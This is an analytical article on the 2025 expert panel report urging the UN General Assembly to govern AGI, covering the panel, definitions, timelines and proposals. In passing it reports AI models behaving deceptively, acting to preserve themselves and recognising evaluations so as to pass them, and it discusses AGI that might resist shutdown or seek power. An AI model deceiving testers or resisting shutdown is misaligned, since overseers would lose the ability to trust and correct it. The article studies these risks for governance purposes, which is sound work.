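# The 2025 expert panel report urging the UN General Assembly to govern artificial general intelligence

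## Who wrote the report and what authority it has

"Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" is a short report by nine experts who call themselves the AGI Panel, chaired by the American futurist Jerome Glenn. It was published on 28 May 2025. The panel defines AGI as AI systems that match or surpass human performance on most cognitive tasks. It thinks such systems could appear before the decade ends, and argues that national and corporate efforts will not be enough to manage them. It therefore asks the United Nations General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four things: an observatory to track progress towards AGI, a certification system for safe AGI, a framework convention (a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols), and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

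### The Assembly, its president and the Council

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can set up a UN body or start treaty negotiations, but its resolutions to states are recommendations, and it cannot order a government or a company to stop doing something.

Member states elect a new General Assembly president for each yearly session by secret ballot, and the regional groups take turns supplying one. Annalena Baerbock, a former German foreign minister, won the post with 167 votes on 2 June 2025, according to Global Issues' *Germany’s Annalena Baerbock elected President of the 80th General Assembly* (2025). The AGI report had come out five days earlier, and the panel had submitted it to the president at the time, Philémon Yang. Baerbock succeeded him that September, and Khalilur Rahman succeeded her in September 2026, as UN News' *‘This is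 not 1945’* (2026) recorded.

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) convened the panel. Its members are former Assembly presidents and, ex officio, the sitting one. In the United Nations' *Request for the inclusion of an additional item in the agenda* (2009), three member states explained that the Council "operates as a think tank" and dated it to 1997. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), on David Wood's blog dw2, gives 1992, and Slovakia's foreign minister, quoted in TASR's *Council of Presidents of UN General Assembly Adopts Bratislava Declaration* (2025), said that the Council "began to be formed in 1996". The 1997 date is the best sourced, since Ukraine, one of the three states behind the 2009 request, counted itself among the Council's founders. The Council seems to have lapsed later. It numbers its meetings from a "revival" in October 2022, the month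 it elected Han Seung-soo, a former South Korean prime minister and Assembly president, as its chairman.

Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine wanted the Assembly to give the Council observer status, which lets an outside organisation take part in the Assembly's work without a vote. The Assembly's legal committee debated the request on 9 December 2009. Under a 1994 decision, an organisation must be intergovernmental to qualify. The American delegate said that the Council was not, and that admitting it would open the way for any prominent think tank, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Debates Texts on Observer Status for Council of Presidents* (2009). Russia's delegate agreed. China's delegate objected that the Council consisted of individuals rather than organisations, and asked to defer the question. Saint Lucia argued that the Council counted as intergovernmental because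 it worked with governments. Even South Africa's delegate, who wanted to recognise the Council somehow, thought observer status very difficult to recommend. Five days later the sponsors withdrew their draft and the committee closed the item without acting on it, according to the United Nations' *Observer status in the General Assembly for the Council of Presidents*.

In April 2025 the Council was still seeking permanent observer status. In a declaration from its meeting in Bratislava, which UN member states received as an annex to the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), it said it hoped to obtain that status before the Assembly's session ended that September. It does not appear to have succeeded. The Council is not on the United Nations' September 2025 list of observer organisations, or among the sixteen observer-status items that the Assembly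 dealt with on 15 December 2025, which are set out in the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*. The Assembly does occasionally make exceptions to the 1994 rule. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association, is on the list of observers.

Former presidents know the Assembly's procedures and the people in it, and they can get a sitting president to fly to their meetings. But as a Council they cannot put anything before the Assembly. Three states had to bring the 2009 request, and the Bratislava text has a UN document number only because Slovakia asked for it to be circulated. No step in the Assembly's procedure depends on the Council, so Wood, on dw2, is too generous in likening it to the British House of Lords, which is a chamber of Parliament that amends and delays bills.

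### From an open letter to a report

Glenn runs the Millennium Project, a futures-research organisation with national branches called nodes. On 9 September 2024 the Project and two partner organisations sent Yang, then the incoming Assembly president, a letter with 230 signatories, *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024). They asked for a special session on AGI, held outside the regular annual session and usually devoted to a single subject. They also wanted a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention on AI, with one part for today's narrower systems and another for AGI, and they expected that a specialised agency might follow. The session, the convention and the agency had therefore all been suggested more than eight months before the report, and before the panel existed. The observatory and the certification system came later; the closest proposal in the letter is national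 licensing.

The Council met in Seoul about seven weeks after the letter and invited Glenn to speak. Glenn (2024) wrote in *Mini Trip Report Korea* that the Council's Seoul Declaration included forming a group to write a statement on AGI for the Assembly's president, which would lead to a special session. He added that he had been asked to help shape the document. The Peninsula's *UNCPGA expresses concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024) reports more loosely that nine former presidents agreed to form a committee of experts to propose a global framework for regulating artificial intelligence. It does not mention AGI or the special session. Both accounts may be fair, but Glenn had more reason than a news agency to notice the part about AGI.

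Another, better-known Seoul Declaration from the same year is unrelated to the panel. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) is a statement by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, dated 21 May 2024.

The Council's terms of reference for the panel are annexed to the report and to its Dutch edition, the Millennium Project's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)*. They called for five to eight members, who would meet online from January 2025 and bring a first version to Bratislava in April. If the Council's chairman accepted the final text, it would go to the Assembly's president by 1 May. The panel ended up with nine members and had its interim report ready on time.

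On 9 April 2025, at a meeting attended by fourteen former presidents, the Council declared that it "welcomes the interim report". It asked the panel to finish the report, after which the chairman should send it to the Assembly's president "for consideration and further action". The Council had therefore approved only a draft. One paragraph of its declaration covers AGI, while most of the rest deals with Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and the choice of the next Secretary-General. TASR's dispatch on the meeting did not mention AGI.

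The Millennium Project published the final report on 28 May. It announced in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) that the Assembly's president had formally received the report and that official UN briefings should follow. It also asked readers to pass the report to journalists and circulate it in their foreign ministries. Delivery to the president gives a document no legal standing, and Yang could not have called a special session himself. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General convenes special sessions at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states.

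### The nine members

Han appointed the panel in his role as the Council's chairman. Its members, including Lan Xue of China and Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea, served as independent experts, so the report does not commit their governments. The members' positions listed below come mainly from the biographies in the report's annex.

| Member | Country | Position that matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Jerome Glenn (chair) | United States | Chief executive of the Millennium Project |
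| Renan Araujo | Brazil | Research manager at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, leading its work on international AGI governance |
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | Computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, Turing Award winner, chair of the International AI Safety Report |
| Joon Ho Kwak | Republic of Korea | Technical adviser at the Korean AI Safety Institute |
| Lan Xue | China | Chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance, dean of a Tsinghua University institute on the subject |
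| Stuart Russell | United Kingdom and United States | Computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and director of its Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| Jaan Tallinn | Estonia | Founder of Skype, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, investor in AGI safety |
| Mariana Todorova | Bulgaria | Bulgaria's representative in a UNESCO group on AI ethics, chair of the Millennium Project's Bulgarian node |
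| José Jaime Villalobos | Costa Rica | Head of multilateral governance at the Future of Life Institute |

Four of the nine belong to two organisations that campaign on AGI. The Millennium Project organised the open letter. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, told the Council that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, has been preparing a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI under Villalobos's lead. Tallinn also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Russell was already associated with the cause, and the Millennium Project's announcement of the open letter quotes him as saying that building AGI before solving the problem of managing it "would be a fatal mistake for human civilization". Araujo's institute does policy research rather than campaigning, but he also works on AGI risk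 there.

This does not discredit the panel, because people who come to think a danger is serious tend to join organisations that work on it, and Bengio and Russell would be on most lists of people to ask about AI. The panel reports that all its members believe AGI might well arrive within this decade, but given where most of the nine came from, that agreement was likely from the start and reveals little about opinion among AI researchers at large. Xue and Kwak's agreement is more informative, since their main posts are in government advice and standards rather than in organisations built around AGI risk.

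### What the mandate settled in advance

The report's focus on AGI and its urgent tone were instructions from the Council rather than findings of the panel. The Council told the panel to write about AGI, which does not yet exist, and not about the narrower AI systems already in use. It also said, in the English wording that dw2 reproduces, that the report "should stress the urgency of addressing AGI issues as soon as possible". Experts who concluded that the matter could wait ten years, or that good rules for present-day systems would also cover AGI, would have had to go against these instructions.

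The terms of reference also already contained the main recommendation, a special session of the Assembly, and described it as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a worldwide conversation about AGI. Mobilising the Assembly was part of the report's stated purpose. According to the background section, many experts expect AGI within one to five years, and it could eventually become a superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that humans cannot control. The brief was not entirely one-sided, since it called for coverage of AGI's opportunities as well as its risks. It also called for work that would not duplicate what UNESCO, the OECD and others had done on AI principles.

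When the open letter went out in 2024, Glenn said that steering the world through the arrival of AGI might prove the "most complex, difficult management problem" in human history. The terms of reference contain nearly the same sentence, about what may be the hardest management challenge humanity has ever faced. Glenn had also been asked in Seoul to help shape the document, so the letter's framing probably passed into the mandate, which the Council then gave to Glenn, who had organised the letter. The panel later added the argument for urgency and for treating AGI separately, along with the outline of the institutions. That argument could still be sound, but because the conclusion came first, the report does not independently confirm what the letter's signatories had already said.

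### Press reports of a UN warning

No UN organ commissioned or wrote the report, and the General Assembly had not voted on it when some news outlets mistook it for an official UN position. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* opens with "The United Nations has warned", and then credits the report to the "United Nations Council of Presidents of the General Assembly". The mistake is understandable given the Council's name. Ghana's delegate had pointed to the problem in the 2009 debate, when he noted that the Council calls itself a council of presidents and not of former presidents.

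The Assembly did create an expert body on AI by its own vote in August 2025, three months after the report came out. The resolution, covered in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has forty members and a remit covering AI in general. Bengio's connection to both panels makes them even easier to confuse. A United Nations briefing in 2026 introduced him as co-chair of the Scientific Panel, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa.

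## Why the report treats AGI as different from current AI

The UN Scientific Panel covers AI in general, so a separate UN effort on AGI makes sense only if AGI raises problems that general work on AI would miss. The AGI Panel thinks it does, because the dangers of current AI come mainly from people misusing it, whereas AGI could plan and carry out harm itself and might do damage that can't be undone. The AGI Panel also argues that work on AGI has to start now, because AGI may arrive this decade, existing UN texts deal with current AI, and new institutions take years to build.

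For this argument to go through, "AGI" has to mean the same thing at every step, and it does not quite.

### Three definitions of AGI

The report's main definition of AGI requires AI to match humans on most cognitive tasks, while its summary requires this on only a range of them, as the Dutch edition from The Millennium Project shows. Neither definition requires a system to act on its own or improve itself.

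The Council had described AGI more specifically in its mandate. It acknowledged that no definition is universally accepted, but held that most experts would agree on "a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its code, and act autonomously" (as quoted by dw2). Such a system would also solve many new problems about as well as humans or better. According to the mandate, current AI cannot do these things.

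By May 2026, Glenn had divided AGI into three stages in slides for the Council. He described an early AGI that equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, a middle stage that can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively, with each improvement helping with the next, and a late stage in which AGI becomes superintelligence. He put the middle stage two to five years away and noted that "some say we have achieved AGI" already, referring to the early stage. His definition of early AGI is almost word for word the one in the report's summary, so some people thought AGI, as the summary defines it, had arrived within a year of the panel's warning.

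Some of the people who say AGI has arrived have products to sell. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026).

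Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. In ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It did less well on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use (72.6%), and on AutomationBench (41.4%). These results are plainly enough for "diverse cognitive tasks", but whether they are enough for "most" depends on how one counts tasks and how reliable a system has to be. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the length of task Astra can handle alone falls by about nine-tenths when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Astra also devises useful notations for itself in new environments, but it does not keep them for the next task.

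Lasting memory was already the weak point of AI in 2025, when two members of the AGI Panel, Bengio and Tallinn, co-authored a stricter definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten abilities from an established theory of human intelligence and measures them with adapted versions of the tests psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because they let a system offset a complete lack of lasting memory with points earned elsewhere. Reynolds's doubt that a system can be generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions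 seems reasonable. It applies with more force to the AGI Panel's definition, since 57% is, read literally, most of the marks.

The mandate's definition is harder to meet. Current models can work alone for long stretches, and they probably speed up the research that produces their successors, which is close to editing their own code. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the same study to mean that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Even on that reading, it has not happened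 yet. The models of late 2026 therefore fit Glenn's early AGI and arguably the report's main definition, but not the mandate's definition or Glenn's middle stage.

OpenAI and Microsoft have stopped relying on the term "AGI" in their contract. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to METR's overview of definitions. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that independent experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and they tied some of Microsoft's research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue to the experts' decision. Six months later they switched to fixed dates in 2030 and 2032, according to Huxiu's *多位行业领袖宣布AGI到来，AI能力测量单位从模型转向系统* (2026). They may have had commercial reasons unrelated to the definition. Still, 193 governments would probably find it harder to agree on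 AGI as a trigger than two companies did.

### Whether AGI could arrive this decade

The panel supports its claim about timing with a METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper measured each model's "time horizon", the time humans typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was then about an hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019, a trend that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) restates. Progress has since outpaced that trend, which would have put the longest horizon at about six hours by September 2026. Astra, released that month, could work alone for 12 hours at the same success rate, according to Huxiu's article on the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later added much longer tasks to METR's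 measure. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which puts the doubling time on METR's earlier plot at four months.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

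METR's tasks are also mostly about software, while "most cognitive tasks" covers much more. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. AI companies can train models intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but the choice of a good research direction is much harder to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to using METR's chart to predict a date for AGI, but a weaker objection to the panel's claim that AGI might well come this decade.

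Other forecasters are more doubtful about even that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median year for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance by 2039, and the chance by 2030 must be much lower.

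However, the survey's definition of AGI was far stricter than the panel's. It required AGI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The respondents also underestimated near-term progress. They expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be between three and four hours, but METR measured one of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

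Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have shifted in both directions since the panel wrote its report. Among the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), all but one of those who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

The premise about timing has held up well, but only for the weaker definitions of AGI. If AGI means matching humans on a range of cognitive tasks, it has arguably arrived, so it cannot be a future technology unlike current AI. If AGI means a system that rewrites and improves itself, Glenn estimates that it will arrive between 2028 and 2031, which is partly beyond the decade. The panel's fears are mostly about such self-improving systems, but most of its evidence on timing is about AGI in the weaker sense.

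### Misuse and autonomy

The panel holds that most of the risk from today's AI comes from people misusing it, while AGI could by itself devise and carry out catastrophic plans that people would be unable to recognise and respond to. It cites findings that AI models of 2024 and early 2025 sometimes behaved deceptively or acted to preserve themselves. It adds that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing such risks with high confidence.

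But all the findings come from current models. If those models already deceive people, current AI is risky even without misuse, and the panel overstates the contrast with AGI. Work on autonomous AI has also already begun. The International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites, described companies investing in AI agents that act, plan and delegate with little or no human oversight (extract in Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents*).

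The panel's reply, that these are precursors, is reasonable. A model that deceives a tester and then gets switched off is a much smaller problem than one that nobody can switch off. Some supporters of AGI governance treat self-modification as a change in kind. The Lifeboat Foundation, for instance, disputes the assumption that the risks "will be resolved incrementally".

The precursor reply works, but it makes the difference between current AI and AGI one of degree, with the same behaviour becoming more dangerous as systems gain capability and freedom to act. A sensible dividing line would then be a measured level of autonomy or resistance to shutdown, which a system might reach well before or well after it matches humans on most cognitive tasks. Systems can be given autonomy without being competent. Huxiu reports that an AI left to run a small San Francisco shop fell behind on the rent,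 approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

Glenn's slides include a dividing line of this kind, which he attributes to the head of Microsoft AI. Under it, a system should be shut down when it can do four things without human involvement: improve itself recursively by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. Human-level performance is not one of these conditions, which fit the panel's worry better than its own definition does.

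### The six outcomes

The panel lists six outcomes that early action should prevent. Only some of them depend on AGI acting by itself.

| Outcome | Main cause in the panel's account | Does current AI raise it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible consequences | AGI that people can no longer oversee | Only in early signs |
| Weapons of mass destruction | States or malicious groups using AGI to build weapons; AGI-controlled swarms | Yes, through misuse |
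| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Terrorists and organised crime using AGI; possibly AGI itself | Yes, through misuse |
| Concentrated power, inequality and instability | A few countries, companies or elites controlling AGI | Yes |
| Existential risks | AGI pursuing its own goals or seeking power; also deliberate misuse | Only in early signs |
| Loss of AGI's benefits | Poor management of the technology | Yes, on a smaller scale |

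The panel's summary presents weapons and attacks on infrastructure as results of AGI acting beyond human oversight, but its detailed list attributes most cases of both to people. The exceptions are swarms and cyberattacks launched by AGI itself, and someone would still have to build and deploy the swarms.

AGI could still make misuse much worse. A system that can guide a small group through every step of building a weapon is more dangerous than one that answers a few of the group's questions. Inequality could also reach a new scale if a handful of owners controlled software that did most of the world's skilled work. These are good reasons to strengthen rules on misuse and market power as AI improves, but they do not require a separate category for AGI, because the people to regulate would still be those who build, own and use AI.

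The case for treating AGI separately therefore rests on irreversible consequences and existential risks, which overlap heavily. An AGI that seeks power and escapes human control would be an example of both.

### Whether the damage could be undone

The panel bases its concern about irreversibility on current trends. Developers are making AI systems more autonomous and better at improving themselves, and the systems increasingly interact with each other and with infrastructure. The panel thinks people might at some point lose control and have no way to regain it. It gives no probability for this and describes no particular sequence of events. Glenn is a little more definite in his slides, where he says that middle-stage AGI might be impossible to turn off if it is not regulated.

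Many experts think this is too speculative to plan around. Bengio, quoted in the slides, says most members of the UN Scientific Panel worry much more about current harms, inequality, human rights and the concentration of power. He describes "pushback against what is more hypothetical" from ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry. He says they would accept a mention of AI deception, but not of loss of control as a plausible consequence.

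Waiting for proof would be a mistake, since the first clear case of an unrecoverable failure would come too late to be of use. But that reasoning applies to any imaginable unrecoverable disaster, however unlikely, so the panel needs some reason to take this one seriously. It offers both early signs in current models and warnings from governments, leading experts and the AI companies themselves. Together these justify precautions, but they are little help in deciding how strong the precautions should be.

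People could also become unable to go back to working without AI, even if no AI seeks power. Huxiu's article on the Microsoft contract argues that as companies redesign their work around AI and cut spare staff, old skills fade until the companies cannot run without it. This could happen with systems that fall well short of AGI and do exactly what their owners ask. The panel's case for acting before a point of no return would apply to this risk too, but the panel's focus on AGI draws attention away from it.

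### What existing UN texts leave out

The panel says that UN work so far has drawn attention to current forms of AI. It lists General Assembly resolutions, the Pact for the Future and its Global Digital Compact, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Glenn (2025) made the same point in *Future of AGI* and said that AGI should come next. He cited two of the resolutions, one initiated by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and one initiated by China on helping countries build AI capacity.

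However, these texts need not exclude AGI, since it would be a form of AI and rules written for AI in general can apply to it. The Council's mandate also exaggerates the difference when it lists the 2023 Bletchley Declaration among texts that focus more on narrower AI. That declaration was largely about the most capable general-purpose models, and it mentioned problems of control. The UN Scientific Panel has not ignored AGI either. Bengio told Glenn that the panel has no working group on AGI but does have one on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and related safety issues. Onmanorama (2026) reports that the panel's preliminary report, launched on 1 July 2026, already calls the risks to societies, security and the human species "too high".

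Yet Bengio's account is also the best evidence for the AGI Panel's view. A body that covers all of AI has to divide its attention, and most of its members care more about harms that people can already see. Loss of control is within the body's remit, but it is still hard to get into the text. A separate session or working group would protect time for it. This argument is about how committees work, so it holds even if no sharp technical line separates AGI from current AI.

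### How long institutions take

The expert panel gives no evidence for its claim that national and international governance will take years to set up, but the UN's own record supports it. Member states agreed to create a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The General Assembly established it the following August, and the scientific panel's preliminary report came out 21 months after the Compact. A treaty would almost certainly take longer than this advisory body, which has no power over any government or company. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double about five times in another 21 months.

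Rules drafted now may fit AGI badly because it does not exist yet. The panel counts uncertainty about how AI will develop among the greatest challenges in governing AGI. It wants to begin the procedures now and keep the response broad, which is reasonable if the early commitments are easy to revise. Governments could accept this approach without believing that AGI will arrive by 2030 or that it differs in kind from current AI. A one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, on the strict definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, would be reason enough to begin.

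## What the report proposes, and how much it specifies

In the Spanish edition, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), the AGI Panel describes the four proposals for its General Assembly session in only nine sentences. A paper meant to bring diplomats together does not need draft statutes, but the panel leaves out some details that determine whether a proposal could work at all.

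### The session

The panel is inconsistent about the kind of meeting it wants. In the summary, it asks for a special session, as in the Council's mandate, but in the main text it asks for a session "specifically on AGI", which could also mean a high-level meeting. A special session has its own agenda and can last several days, while a high-level meeting takes up a day or less of the regular session, often in late September, when presidents and ministers are in New York. The UN's *Delegates Handbook* lists high-level meetings on sea level rise for 24 September 2026 and on pandemics for the following day.

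Article 20 of the UN Charter, quoted in the United Nations' *Special Sessions*, allows special sessions "as occasion may require". The Assembly can set a date itself, without waiting for a request from the Security Council or a majority of member states (now 97). A single member state can also request a session. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, the Secretary-General must then ask all the others whether they agree. If a majority agrees within 30 days, the Secretary-General must convene the session within another 15 days.

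A special session could therefore open about six weeks after a single government asked for it, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Both would be good reasons to call this the fastest route, as the Council of Presidents does without giving reasons. However, that estimate excludes the time a government needs to find 96 others who agree and to negotiate a text with them. The Assembly decided in December 2018 to hold a special session on corruption and held it in June 2021. In May 2026, Glenn still listed a request from member states among the next steps for the Council of Presidents to discuss.

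Critics could object that a session produces only speeches and a declaration, and the panel could reply that the Assembly can also open treaty negotiations or commission a study, and that somebody has to put AGI on its agenda first. By November 2025 the panel's chair, in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025), was calling for an Assembly session "to discuss and agree to" the four proposals rather than only consider them. A high-level meeting would probably be enough to make governments aware of AGI. A special session is worth the extra trouble only if states arrive with a nearly finished text.

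### The observatory

The observatory would track research and development relevant to AGI and give member states early warnings about AI security. The AGI Panel wants it to draw on the UN Scientific Panel and on UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology. The UNESCO method assesses how prepared a country is to use AI ethically, so it would be little help in detecting that a laboratory had trained something dangerous. The reliance on the UN Scientific Panel is circular, because the AGI Panel also says the observatory would support the UN Scientific Panel's work, and neither body has the job of collecting the data.

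The data the observatory needs would also be hard to get. Companies test and use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so an observatory that relied on published papers and public models would often issue its warnings late. To warn early, it would need access to unreleased models, figures on the computing power behind large training runs, and reports of incidents inside the companies. Companies might share some of this voluntarily, but a government would have to compel them to share the rest. The AGI Panel does not give the observatory a right of access or ask any government to provide one.

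The UN Scientific Panel assesses published evidence and reports periodically, whereas an observatory providing a warning service would have to monitor constantly and issue warnings within days. That is a reasonable answer to governments that might also wonder why they should pay for an observatory when they already have the Scientific Panel. Still, the AGI Panel's chair has also pursued a cheaper option. According to The Millennium Project, the priorities the Council discussed with Baerbock over dinner in autumn 2025 included an AGI working group inside the Scientific Panel. Glenn's list for May 2026 includes the working group but has no separate item for the observatory. A working group would be easier to set up, but it would have no more access to laboratories than the rest of the Scientific Panel.

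If the observatory told 193 governments exactly how a new model could help someone make a pathogen, the warning itself would spread the danger. The observatory would need rules on who receives which details, but the AGI Panel has not suggested any.

### Certification

Some editions of the report have no certification proposal. In the English text that dw2 reproduced the day after publication, the heading about an international system of best practices and certification is followed by a paragraph on the need for "robust governance structures", copied from the earlier section on the purpose of UN governance. The Dutch edition from The Millennium Project and the Korean edition, UNCPGA's *인공 일반 지능(AGI)으로의 전환 거버넌스* (2025), have the same repeated paragraph.

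This is almost certainly a copying error. The Spanish edition and the Portuguese one, UNCPGA's *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral* (2025), both have proper text in that place, and Glenn put an English version on slides in 2025. Still, anyone who read only the faulty text would learn nothing about one of the four proposals except its name.

The certification proposal is two sentences long. The panel wants an international system to identify best practices and to certify the security, development and use of AGI. It adds that international trust depends on verifying that AGI is aligned with human values, behaves in a controlled and non-deceptive way, and comes from a secure development process. The panel does not specify who would issue certificates, what evidence they would require, or what would happen to a system that failed. It also does not make clear whether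 a certificate would cover a model, a company or a country.

Nobody can yet certify that an advanced AI system is aligned and non-deceptive. Testers mostly judge a model by its behaviour, which a deceptive model could fake during a test. The panel's footnotes include a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation. A good score from such a model may mean that it is well aligned or that it recognised the test. If AGI can edit its own code, as the mandate assumes, it might also change after certification, and the certificate would no longer describe it accurately.

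If the panel is right that developers have no reliable way to prevent the worst risks, an honest certifier would have to reject every AGI, and certification would amount to a ban until the research improved. Some supporters of the report might welcome a ban, but governments should know if they are voting for one. A lenient certifier could be worse than none, because a UN certificate would reassure people that an AGI was safe when the certifier could not know that.

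It would be more realistic to certify what companies do. An auditor can check whether a company protects its models from theft, runs agreed tests and reports incidents. Glenn's 2025 slides include such checks, covering firewalls, secure infrastructure and staff vetting. A certificate of careful development would be useful as long as nobody mistook it for proof that the system is safe.

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a short proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is much more specific than the panel's report. Hassabis suggests an American standards body that would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests relevant to national security. A model would count as "Frontier-class" once it passed certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, which the body would keep updating. Industry would provide most of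 the money. These choices are definite enough to argue about. For example, companies that pay for a tester may gain influence over it, and the body would only encourage best practices.

### The framework convention

The convention is the most detailed of the proposals. It would set shared objectives and flexible protocols for managing AGI's risks and sharing its benefits. It would sort AGI into risk tiers and require international action in proportion to the risk. The panel mentions technical standards, licensing and, for higher-risk AGI, joint research facilities. The convention would also include red lines (behaviours or capabilities that states do not allow) and tripwires (capabilities that trigger a response agreed in advance by states when they appear).

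The panel cites *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) for its proposed convention. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare, Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank where panel member Villalobos is a senior research associate. The paper proposes a convention on global-scale AI challenges, with protocols added as particular problems become pressing. The AGI Panel narrowed this to AGI, so states would have to agree on what counts as AGI before they knew whether the treaty applied to a system. Under the CIGI version, they could write a protocol on, say, AI-assisted weapons without settling that definition.

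For red lines and tripwires, the panel cites Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) and a World Economic Forum article that Russell co-wrote. Karnofsky gives concrete candidates, such as a model's ability to guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon, but the panel adopts none of them. It also leaves unclear how red lines fit with joint facilities. The tiers would have to separate high-risk AGI that states would build together in a shared laboratory from AGI that crosses a red line and should not be built at all.

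Framework conventions can take years to produce binding limits. States adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emission targets, the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005. The ozone treaties are the usual counterexample. States signed the Vienna Convention, which contained few firm duties, in 1985 and agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later. It was in force by 1989. As with ozone-destroying chemicals, a small number of companies make AI. But chemical makers could switch to substitutes, an option not open to a government that hopes to gain an advantage from AGI. Negotiating a first protocol alongside the convention, with at least one tripwire in it, would reduce the risk of another thirteen-year wait.

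### The agency

The panel recommends only a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible, "ideally in an expedited process". Yet the report's conclusion lists "a dedicated AGI agency" as part of its approach, which seems to assume that the study will favour one. In the November 2025 slides, Glenn urged people to write to their president or foreign minister asking for a General Assembly session that would lead to an agency, and wanted everything done within three years.

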